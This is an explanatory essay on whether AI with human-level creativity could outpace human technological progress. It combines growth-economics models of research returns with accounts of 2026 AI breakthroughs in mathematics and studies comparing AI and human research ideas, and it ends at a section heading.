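# Would AI with human-level creativity outpace human technological progress?

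## What would it mean for machines to outpace human technological progress?

Technological progress is the growth in what people know how to make and do. People have so far done almost all of the inventing behind it, but artificial intelligence (AI) may change that. If AI systems could invent as well as people do, technology might advance faster than it has under human inventors alone, and the economy might grow faster too. Discussions of this prospect often conflate three claims. The first is that machines, or the firms that run them, will gain a technological lead, meaning they will have better technology than anyone who relies on human inventors. The second is that productivity, the output the whole economy gets from the same labour and equipment, will rise by more each year than it did before. The third is that a machine sector will outgrow the industry that people run. In this sector,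 machines do the work and much of the output goes to building and running more machines.

Any of these can be true while the other two are false. Computing is the standard example of a lead that did not speed up productivity. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, compare Colossus, a British machine of 1943 that made about 500,000 arithmetic operations a second, with a supercomputer of 2016 that peaked at 9 × 10^16. Speed rose roughly a hundred-billion-fold, yet economic growth did not accelerate and may even have slowed. One of the three, Charles Jones of Stanford University, makes the same point about desktop computers in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but are plainly not 100 million times more productive. Arithmetic is a narrow skill, and a lead in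 invention itself would affect more of the economy, so the comparison shows only that a huge advantage in one activity can leave overall economic growth unchanged.

Productivity growth can rise even if machines hold no lead and run no industry, for example when AI systems do the research and ordinary firms, staffed by people, use the results. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) models such a case, in which AI replaces people in research and development (R&D) but production still needs workers. Progress may be much faster for a time, but long-run technology growth then settles at half the rate of population growth, up from a third. If the population grows at 1 per cent a year, long-run technology growth rises from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year.

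A machine sector can outgrow human industry without any invention. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest version, machines can do everything workers do, including build more machines. Suppose that each year a machine produces output worth half its cost, its owners reinvest 70 per cent of that output, and 5 per cent of all machines wear out. The stock of machines then grows by 30 per cent a year (0.5 × 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.30) with no change in technology. Trammell and Korinek conclude that, under almost any standard assumption, automating production alone would raise the growth rate dramatically, whereas automating R&D alone might not.

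### From Good's machine to the growth economists

The idea that machines might take over invention predates economic research on it. The British statistician Irving John Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. However, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good* includes a remark that machines have the advantage in routine calculation and people have the advantage in imagination.

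Good's argument establishes that a loop could exist, but not how much each round of improvement would yield or how much harder the next round would be. The outcome depends on both. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* recounts that economists were slow to take up the question. In a draft of September 2017, Aghion and colleagues raised the possibility that AI would eventually "exceed human creativity in inventing new ideas and new technologies" and replace even the most skilled researchers. They then added AI to the equations that growth economists already used for human discovery, which gave Good's verbal argument parameters that researchers could try to measure.

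Good's machine far surpasses every human being, but the question here assumes only human-level creativity, which means producing new and useful ideas at the rate and quality of a skilled human researcher. "Rate" means ideas per year of research work. The definition doesn't specify how many such systems exist, how much calendar time each one needs to do a year's work, or what it costs to run. A single system that matched one good chemist and cost a billion dollars a year would qualify, as would ten million cheap copies of it, though the economic consequences would be very different.

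### Why growth depends on ideas

Output per person in the United States has grown at about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. More machinery per worker cannot explain such sustained growth, because each extra machine of the same kind adds less than the one before it. Schooling cannot explain it either, because people cannot keep adding years of school forever. Ideas are different because they are non-rival, meaning that any number of people or machines can use an idea at once without using it up. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives the example of office software: a million workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same spreadsheet program.

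A firm that wants to double its output can build an identical factory, with identical machines and an equally large workforce. It does not have to invent the product again, so doubling the physical inputs is enough, and any improvement in the design raises output further. Economists call this increasing returns to ideas and physical inputs taken together. It means that average income depends on the total stock of ideas in use, whereas it depends on the number of machines per person. It also means that a discovery made by an AI system is, at least in principle, as useful to human workers as one made by a person.

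Nobody can count ideas directly, so economists usually measure technology through total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. They work out how much growth came from extra labour, schooling and equipment, and attribute the remainder to TFP. In Jones's rough accounts for the United States since the 1950s, growth of 2 per cent a year in output per person breaks down as follows:

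| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Capital relative to output | about 0 |
| TFP | 1.3 |

TFP is an imperfect measure of invention. Jones attributes about 0.3 of the 1.3 points to better use of existing resources, mainly because falling discrimination let more women and Black Americans into work that suited their talents. TFP also declined for two decades in Italy and Spain, probably not because those countries lost technical knowledge. Countries also benefit from ideas developed elsewhere. Luxembourg and Singapore, which have few researchers, did not grow rich on their own inventions. A country's productivity record is therefore poor evidence of who did the inventing, and this will still be true when some of the inventors are machines.

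### The idea production function

To ask what extra inventors would do, economists use an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new discoveries from the research effort put in and the knowledge already held. A common form is

dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is research effort, the combined input from people, AI systems, computing power and equipment (in Jones's version it is just the number of researchers). The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much discoveries increase with research effort. Doubling the effort doubles discoveries if λ is 1, but multiplies them by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results.

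The exponent β (beta) measures diminishing returns to research, the tendency of each advance to need more effort than the last. If β is zero, a fixed research effort keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate. If β is above zero, the same effort yields a shrinking percentage gain each year, and if β is above 1, the absolute yearly gain shrinks too.

Dividing both sides by A turns the equation into one for the growth rate of technology, g_A:

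g_A = L^λ / A^β

Suppose now that technology is on a steady path, growing by the same percentage every year. The left side is then constant, so the right side must be too, and the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same pace. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of research effort, g_L. The bottom grows at β times the growth rate of technology. Setting the two equal gives

λ g_L = β g_A, and so g_A / g_L = λ/β = r

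This ratio, r, measures the returns to research. It is the percentage growth in technology that 1 per cent growth in research effort sustains in the long run. In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, Fernald and Jones (2014) divided technology growth of 1.61 per cent a year by research growth of 4.2 per cent and got 0.38. Trammell and Korinek use about one third, based on work by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb. At one third, research effort has to grow by 3 per cent a year, doubling about every 23 years, to keep technology growing at 1 per cent a year.

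Individual fields differ widely from the average. In computer chips, the density of transistors grew at a steady 35 per cent or so a year from 1971, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. Jones converts this into a β of about 0.2, which gives an r of about 5 if λ is 1. For corn and soybeans, β is around 6 or 7, so r is nearer 0.15. Jones also suspects that official figures miss a good deal of research input, such as the work of starting a new firm, and it is unclear how much German, Japanese or Chinese research belongs in an American calculation. The historical data provide a much better estimate of r than of λ or β separately. Trammell and Korinek point out that λ and β could both be very low or both be high and give the same r. The difference matters for AI because a low λ would mean that suddenly adding many new researchers, human or artificial, achieved little at first.

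### When more of one thing replaces another

The equation treats research effort as a single quantity, but research consists of many tasks, and AI may take over some of them long before others. The effect then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. (Formally, it is the percentage change in the ratio in which firms use two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent.) If a bus company buys twenty more buses but hires no more drivers, it can't run the new buses, so the elasticity between buses and drivers is close to zero. The elasticity between buses from two different manufacturers is very high, because the company can use either.

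Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* applies the idea to a laboratory where robots can analyse data but only humans can run experiments. If much more analysis can substitute for a few experiments, progress might be almost as fast as if robots could do both jobs. Otherwise, progress is limited by how fast humans can run experiments.

Suppose discovery depends equally on analysis and experiments, and AI makes analysis a hundred times more plentiful while the number of experiments stays the same. In the formula economists normally use, an elasticity of substitution of 2 between the two gives about 30 times as many discoveries, and an elasticity of 1 gives ten times as many. At an elasticity of one half, discoveries not quite double, and no amount of analysis could take them past double. Experiments are then a weak link, an essential task that limits total output however well the other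 tasks go.

### Higher levels and faster growth

"Faster progress" can describe three paths that look alike for a few years and then diverge. The mildest is a one-time rise in the level of technology. Suppose r is one third, with λ at 1 and β at 3, and technology is growing at 1 per cent a year. If AI doubled research effort overnight, and effort then kept growing at its old pace, technology growth would jump to 2 per cent. But the advances would use up the easier discoveries sooner, and growth would gradually slow. By Jones's figures for these values, it would fall halfway back to 1 per cent in about 14 years. Technology would end up 26 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, with growth back at 1 per cent a year.

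Level effects can be large. By the same arithmetic, a hundredfold jump in research effort would leave technology about 4.6 times higher, a gain that would otherwise take a century and a half. Much of past human progress also consists of level effects. Jones estimates that more than 80 per cent of American growth since 1950 came from rising schooling, a growing share of people in research, better use of talent and similar shifts, which cannot go on for ever. Population growth, the only source of permanent growth in that model, contributed about 0.3 percentage points of the 2 per cent annual growth. Jones infers that growth at the technological frontier could slow markedly, so the human pace with which machines are compared may itself be about to fall.

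For technology to grow permanently faster, research effort must also grow permanently faster. If effort grew at 6 per cent a year instead of 3, technology growth in the example would rise from 1 to 2 per cent and stay there.

In the most dramatic case, the growth rate itself keeps rising. Aghion and colleagues distinguish a "Type I" explosion, in which growth rates rise without limit but remain finite at every date, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. Strictly speaking, only Type II is explosive growth, and a model produces it only if research effort expands fast enough to more than offset diminishing returns. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the date is best read as the point by which something outside the model must have slowed growth. Some economists use "explosive" more loosely, for a fixed growth rate about ten times today's.

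Even fixed rates diverge quickly once they compound:

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 times |
| 5% | 14 years | 3.4 times |
| 15% | 5 years | 33 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 700 times |

People who follow AI closely hold views that range from near the top of this table to near the bottom. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) cites an article in *The Economist* on technologists who expect machines better than most people at most desk jobs to raise annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) to between 20 and 30 per cent, or more. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) discusses a recent essay by Jones and concludes from it that nearly the opposite will happen. Jones accepts that AI capabilities have grown very rapidly and will continue to. The two camps differ mainly over how much, and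 how soon, that improvement will raise the output of the whole economy.

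## Does AI already match human creativity?

AI already matches human creativity in mathematics, at least in solving problems that people have already posed. In 2026, AI systems settled questions on which specialists had made little progress for decades. The evidence in other fields is thinner and less favourable to AI.

Creative research requires posing a problem, generating ideas for solving it, choosing which ideas to pursue, carrying them out and judging the result. These tasks call for different abilities, and an AI system may do some of them better than any person while leaving the rest to people. It therefore matters who did what in each discovery.

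### The unit distance conjecture

The best-documented case is from May 2026, when an internal model at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a flat surface. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found an arrangement that gives somewhat more and conjectured that no other arrangement could improve on it by much.

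Erdős started with a square grid of n points and looked for a distance that many pairs share. One such distance is the square root of 65, because 65 is the sum of two squares in two different ways (1 + 64 and 16 + 49). Any point well inside the grid has 16 others at exactly that distance. Shrinking the grid until that distance equals one therefore gives about 8n pairs of points one unit apart. The prime factors of 65, 5 and 13, both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying by 17, another such prime, raises the number of neighbours from 16 to 32. Each further prime of this type doubles it again, but the primes get larger, and the grid has to grow to fit the longer distance. The number of pairs rises as n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n increases, so the total grows only slightly faster than n.

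Grid points correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. There are many richer number systems, called number fields, and a field's degree is roughly the number of dimensions it needs. Erdős used more and more primes in one number system, while the OpenAI model kept the primes fixed and used number systems of ever higher degree. In a suitable system, one ordinary prime splits into many factors, which supply the extra neighbours. The model then projected the high-dimensional pattern onto the plane. For infinitely many values of n, this gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a positive number that doesn't shrink as n grows. According to OpenAI (2026), Will Sawin of Princeton has since shown that δ can be 0.014.

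Nine mathematicians, including Sawin, examined the proof. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom et al., 2026) traces most of its ingredients to earlier work. Number theorists already knew how to build the necessary sequences of number fields, and coding theorists had used them. The new idea was to let the degree of these fields grow without limit for this problem. Sawin explains that people had missed it because replacing Erdős's number system with any other single one gives the same bound, so nothing suggests that a sequence of them would help. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of raising the degree, but found the idea too unwieldy to pursue.

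Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, says that to find the counterexample, a good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős firmly believed, persist with other number systems and know the relevant part of number theory well. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a group of suitable experts would have found it with moderate effort. But nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. On this reading, the model's advantage was its patience and wide knowledge, and humans could have taken each of the individual steps.

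People contributed before and after the model produced its proof. OpenAI's staff ran the model on a collection of Erdős's problems to see whether it could contribute to research. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that Lijie Chen used the model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney were the first to verify the answer. The outside mathematicians then simplified the argument, which had used several primes where one is enough.

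### From counterexamples to proofs

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and one of the nine, at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof would probably have needed a major new idea.

Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. An expert who lacks a hint of k bits can try all 2^k possibilities instead, so a 10-bit hint saves about a thousand attempts and a 30-bit hint about a billion. If a machine can try a thousand times as many approaches as a person, it can manage with only about ten fewer bits of hints. Gowers guessed that the unit distance proof needed a fairly short set of hints ("look for a counterexample" is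 one), and that the celebrated human proof of a related conjecture on distances would have needed a much longer one. But he also bet that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked.

Two months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. He had found it with the company's model Fable 5, as Monash Lens recounts in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. According to the conjecture, any such map that is reversible near every point is reversible overall, so no two inputs give the same output. Alpöge's map gives the same output for three different inputs, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2).

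Anyone can confirm the counterexample with pencil and paper, but finding it was much harder. Terence Tao calculates in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that 1,299 equations have to hold at once, while a general polynomial of that degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

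The result on matrix multiplication goes further still. Computers constantly multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The schoolbook method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n^3 steps. Volker Strassen cut this to about n^2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 researchers had reached about n^2.371. Many expected the limit to be n^2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models found the limit in two months. A preprint of 2 October gave a method that takes about n^2.25 steps, and another of 24 November proved that no method can do better.

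That second half must cover every possible algorithm, including ones nobody has thought of, so unlike a counterexample, it could not have been found by luck. The proof works by contradiction. If any algorithm beat 9/4, repeated use of it would shrink a particular type of network below the minimum size that a separate theorem sets. The core of the argument is a new way of assigning values to tables of numbers so that the values behave like distances. Previous lower bounds had shown only that the work must exceed n^2 by a constant factor, such as 2.5.

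On the same day in November, OpenAI released two results on linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan under fixed constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of lorries. One is an algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have. The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The possible plans form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and the standard simplex method walks along its edges from corner to corner. The conjecture held that a reasonably short walk always exists. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts calls these the two big open problems in optimisation.

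*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) provides an unusually direct comparison with human effort. Gil Kalai had led open online collaborations on the Hirsch problem in 2010 and on the "sunflower" conjecture, about patterns of overlap among sets, in 2015 and 2016. Neither group solved its problem. OpenAI released solutions to both on 24 November, including a proof of the sunflower conjecture.

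| Problem | Where the question came from | Who or what checked the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | Erdős, 1946; OpenAI staff ran the model on a set of his problems | OpenAI mathematicians, then outside experts |
| Jacobian conjecture | An old conjecture; Akhil Mathew prompted the question | Short calculation; the proof checkers Lean and Isabelle |
| Matrix multiplication | Open since Strassen's method of 1969 | Lean; several researchers also re-proved the upper bound |
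| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | A weaker form of Warren Hirsch's conjecture of 1957 | Lean |

Lean and Isabelle are proof assistants, programs that verify every logical step of an argument written in a formal language. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) supplies the Isabelle check and records Mathew's part. People have also worked to understand the results. Rafael Pass found a separate proof of the faster matrix multiplication method, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives a concrete version.

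These discoveries show how good the best AI work is, but matching human creativity also requires producing such work at a comparable rate. Willison (2026) notes that ten results announced around the start of August cost under $2,000 each, by OpenAI's account, and that the main question in each problem had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. If only one in fifty attempts at that cost worked, each success would have cost about $100,000, comparable to a researcher's annual salary. Wood similarly complains that the unit distance result does not show how often models have claimed a proof and been wrong.

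### Research ideas in other fields

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) tested whether AI can propose good projects in an experimental field. The study recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Some wrote new research ideas, and others reviewed human and AI ideas without knowing which was which. The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones and slightly less feasible.

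A reviewer who reads a proposal has to guess whether it will work. In the follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out ideas assigned at random, 19 from people and 24 from the AI system. Each participant spent about 100 hours on average, ran the experiments and wrote a short paper. They could change experimental details such as the choice of dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers scored the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. The average scores, out of 10, were as follows:

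| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, and the AI ideas' early lead disappeared. When each project is counted once, the final differences between the two groups are small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that the AI ideas ended up worse. It does show that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas on paper. Scores for the proposals and the finished projects were only weakly related in most cases, and the more exciting an AI proposal had looked, the less exciting the finished work tended to be.

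The model in these experiments is more than two years old and far weaker than those that solved the mathematical problems, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. The problem with the method still matters, because scoring ideas only on paper can make any model, however good, look more creative than it is.

### How similar are AI ideas to one another?

The newer *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compares the range of human and AI ideas instead of scoring ideas one by one. The researchers collected 11,683 published papers from machine learning and the natural sciences, and identified four to eight earlier studies that had probably inspired each paper. They gave the titles and abstracts of those studies to nine AI models, asked each model for a new idea, and compared the results with the published papers.

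The models repeatedly proposed connecting things that other researchers had studied separately. This was the motive for 47 to 64 per cent of the AI ideas, depending on the model, compared with 12 per cent of the human papers. Between 23 and 39 per cent of the AI ideas worked mainly by combining or unifying existing approaches, compared with 5 per cent of the human papers. People more often set out to explain a puzzle, measure something new, build a tool or find out where a method fails. Even for the model whose mix of motives was closest to the human one, more than a third of the ideas would have had to move to a different category of motive to match the human mix.

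Individually, though, the better models' ideas compare well with the human ones. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how precisely an idea identifies the obstacle it is meant to overcome, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.60 and the human papers 2.56. The set-up also puts the models at some disadvantage. Anyone given a few related abstracts and asked for a new idea may look for links between them, whereas the researchers had read much more and had talked to colleagues. And each model was compared with thousands of research teams, whose ideas had all been good enough to publish.

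In mathematics, there are signs that AI systems converge on the same solutions. After OpenAI's announcement, *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system in which many AI agents work together, attempted the unit distance problem. It ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with no internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft built on the same central construction that OpenAI's model had used.

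*The Strong Secretary Conjecture is True for Linear Matroids* (Verdugo, 2026) reports a closer coincidence. The paper is about choosing well among options that arrive one at a time, and its main proof came out of a conversation with ChatGPT early on 15 September. On 17 September, just before its release, the work turned out to match a manuscript that another team had posted the day before, with an essentially identical approach. It is unclear whether the other team also used AI, and people have always made simultaneous discoveries.

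Similarity matters for growth because duplicated work lowers λ, the exponent on research effort in the idea production function. Ten thousand copies of a model that all pursue the same few ideas may discover little more than a handful of copies would. Human researchers also duplicate one another's work, but they differ in training, taste and stubbornness.

### Do models only recombine what people already know?

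Some sceptics think that AI cannot originate anything. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), whose growth model assumes that only human brains create new ideas, cites two arguments for this view. One is the philosopher John Searle's 1980 argument that running a program is not enough for genuine understanding. That may be true, but it implies nothing about what the program will produce. A valid proof is just as useful to an engineer whether or not its author understood it.

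Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg make an argument that is easier to test. They hold that AI predicts from past data, so its output is backward-looking and imitative, while people form theories about what might be true and look for evidence. If so, a model should tend to follow prevailing opinion. Yet almost everyone who had worked on the unit distance problem believed Erdős's conjecture, and most of the model's recorded reasoning went into trying to disprove it, as Arul Shankar points out in the paper by Alon and colleagues. Likewise, many specialists had expected the matrix exponent to be 2. Models can evidently reach correct results that contradict the consensus in their training data.

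A milder objection is that AI only combines existing tools in new ways. This is largely correct for the unit distance result, and Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, agrees. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes him as saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The physicist and computer scientist Henry Yuen makes a similar point in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, about an OpenAI model that extended one of his proofs. He thinks the model got past the limits of his strategy with techniques that specialists in other branches of mathematics probably knew already, but he also describes the key step as a leap of intuition.

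But human discovery is often recombination as well. Mi and colleagues describe the brain as recombining knowledge that AI has refined, so by their account, recombination cannot be what separates people from machines. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, compares the unit distance proof with a few famous human results, generally considered original, that settled well-known problems with short, clever arguments.

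The more serious question is whether AI can build new theory. Bloom suspected that the unit distance counterexample would slightly disappoint some specialists, because it brought no powerful new tools to geometry, as a proof of the conjecture probably would have. Litt observed in May that mathematicians in his area spend years developing programmes of theory, and that AI had so far made little difference there. The matrix result of November looks like a step towards new theory, since its 111 pages introduce new objects as well as new uses for old ones. It will take longer than a few weeks to find out whether other mathematicians come to rely on those objects as tools.

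### Choosing problems and checking answers

People posed all the problems behind these results, usually decades earlier, and had already decided that they were important. OpenAI describes this as the proper arrangement, in which people choose the problems that matter and interpret the results. That describes how the company worked, but doesn't show whether a model could have chosen well. The nearest thing to a test is the comparison by Chen and colleagues, in which models had to decide what was worth investigating. The models came up with reasonable motives, but from a much narrower range than people did.

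It is not always clear how much guidance the models received. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked the model to do or how far its researchers steered the work. An OpenAI model also proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down by predicting infinite speeds. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denies this. The dispute does not affect the proof's validity, which has been checked in Lean, but it does affect how much of the credit for choosing the problem and the approach belongs to people.

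The evidence on how well AI chooses among possible solutions is more mixed. The unit distance model went through many approaches quickly and, by Shankar's account, pursued the right one methodically once it appeared. But OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that when the company entered First Proof, an earlier trial of AI on research mathematics, its staff sometimes picked the best of several attempts themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) mentions a "lack of taste" as one reason AI research might continue to depend on people.

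There is a strong case that AI can carry out a mathematical argument as well as humans can, and on some problems it is now ahead. But nobody has shown that it matches humans at proposing and completing experimental projects. The best controlled trial relied on people to do the experiments and used a model that is now obsolete.

Much of this difference arises because some results are harder to check than others. According to Maier, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts in October, none of which had been checked in Lean, after a sign error was found. Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to persuade people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

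A low success rate hardly matters when a proof checker can test the results. Suppose one idea in a hundred is good. If software can test each idea in minutes, a laboratory can find the good one and discard the rest. If each test instead takes a skilled researcher 103 hours, the average in the experiment by Si and colleagues, testing all hundred takes 10,300 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

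A result can also pass a check without being useful. Huiberts reports that the smallest solid in the Hirsch disproof has 10^(10^19) dimensions, and that practical versions of the simplex method don't work the way the conjecture assumed. Maier expects the matrix result to leave everyday computing unchanged. An idea meant to raise productivity has to work in a factory, a hospital or a power station, and a proof checker can't establish whether it will.

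## Why might equal creativity still give machines faster progress?

Suppose AI systems come to match a skilled researcher in every field, including those that depend on experiments. One such system would contribute about as much as one extra scientist, but the argument for faster progress is that companies would run many. A person needs more than twenty years of upbringing and education before doing any research, and each new scientist has to start from the beginning. A company can train a model once and then run as many copies as it has chips for, each starting with everything the model learned in training. The copies can also work through nights and weekends. What one copy learns on the job does not automatically reach the others, but it can write up its results for them to read within minutes.

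A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence gives rough numbers for this argument. Training a large model takes far more computing than running it, so the chips that trained it can then run a huge number of copies. The post estimates 3 billion copies for a hypothetical GPT-8, four generations after OpenAI's GPT-4. These could work around the clock instead of eight hours a day, so they would do the work of 9 billion people. About 20 million people worldwide work in research and development today. If the equivalent of 2 billion people were added, the world's research effort would be about a hundred times larger. The post is about superhuman systems, but the same count applies to copies that are only as good as a human researcher.

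There is a loose historical precedent. By the post's guess, research effort is about a thousand times greater than it was two thousand years ago, and the world economy's annual growth has risen from less than 0.1 per cent to about 3 per cent.

### A workforce that grows tenfold a year

The returns to research, r, give a first estimate of how much faster technology would advance:

g_A = r × g_R

Here g_R is the growth rate of research effort, whether people or machines supply it. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an r of 0.32 for the American economy. That figure comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found in one industry after another that research effort was rising while each researcher achieved less.

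American research effort grew 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3 per cent a year, according to Bloom and colleagues. With that rate, the formula gives technology growth of 0.32 × 4.3, or about 1.4 per cent a year. Over the same period, the growth that each unit of research effort produced fell 41-fold, so technology was growing only about 56 per cent as fast at the end as at the beginning (23/41). The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) estimates that the United States would have to double its research effort every 13 years to hold growth constant.

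Now suppose AI systems do the research. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Suppose also that better algorithms triple what the same computing power can do each year, a common estimate for training. The number of human-level researchers that the world's chips can run then grows about tenfold a year (3.3 × 3). For growth this fast, it is simplest to raise the yearly multiple to the power r, which gives 10^0.32, or 2.09. Technology would therefore grow by 109 per cent a year. At the human pace of 1.4 per cent a year, the same advance takes more than 50 years.

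This result depends on several assumptions:

- AI does every research task, from choosing the problem to running the experiment.
- Each copy stays at human level, so all gains in efficiency go into running more copies.
- Efficiency gains in training carry over to the cost of running a model.
- Research keeps a constant share of the world's AI chips.
- The AI workforce keeps growing tenfold a year for long enough to reach the long-run path.
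- The historical value of r still holds, although the AI workforce would grow 23-fold in about 16 months, whereas human research effort took some 75 years.

Most of these are generous to AI, so 109 per cent a year is an upper bound on what a larger workforce alone could achieve at this value of r, not a forecast. The calculation takes the growth of the workforce as given and leaves out any feedback from better AI to more research.

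The assumption that AI does every task matters most. If people still do some essential tasks, extra copies of the AI have to wait for them. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, by Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, studies a milder case, in which researchers use much more computing but remain necessary. It uses data on 151 computer vision systems to estimate how much progress in that field depended on computing and how much on people. It calculates that if all American research came to rely on computing to the same degree, productivity would grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as its average over the previous 70 years. That would be a large change by historical standards, but far smaller than growth of 109 per cent a year.

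The assumption about running costs matters less than one might expect. Because the example keeps each copy at human level, the relevant measure is the cost of running a model of fixed ability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses falling prices at fixed performance as a proxy for this cost. Epoch AI finds that these prices have fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. Those declines are much faster than threefold, but they partly reflect cheaper chips, which the example has already counted, and prices can also fall because sellers accept lower profits. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of November 2026 gives a narrower measure. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so other improvements contributed a factor of about 1.8.

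| Yearly growth in research effort | What it assumes | Long-run technology growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | Human research effort since the 1930s | 1.4% |
| 2.5 times | New AI computing capacity at its pace since 2024, no efficiency gains | 34% |
| 3.3 times | Total AI computing capacity since 2022, no efficiency gains | 47% |
| 4.6 times | Capacity to run AI agents over the past year | 63% |
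| 10 times | Computing capacity and a threefold efficiency gain | 109% |

Even the slowest AI workforce in the table would make technology grow at more than twenty times the human rate. But computing capacity may not keep growing at these speeds. By Epoch AI's count, growth in quarterly additions to capacity has slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

The value of r is also disputable. Ando, Bessen and Wang, cited by Mi and colleagues, find that research in American manufacturing has become better at producing useful ideas. They attribute slower productivity growth to rivalry, as firms make one another's technology obsolete more quickly. If they are right, an r of 0.32 understates how productive research is, but rival firms with AI researchers might make one another's work obsolete even faster.

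### Too many researchers at once

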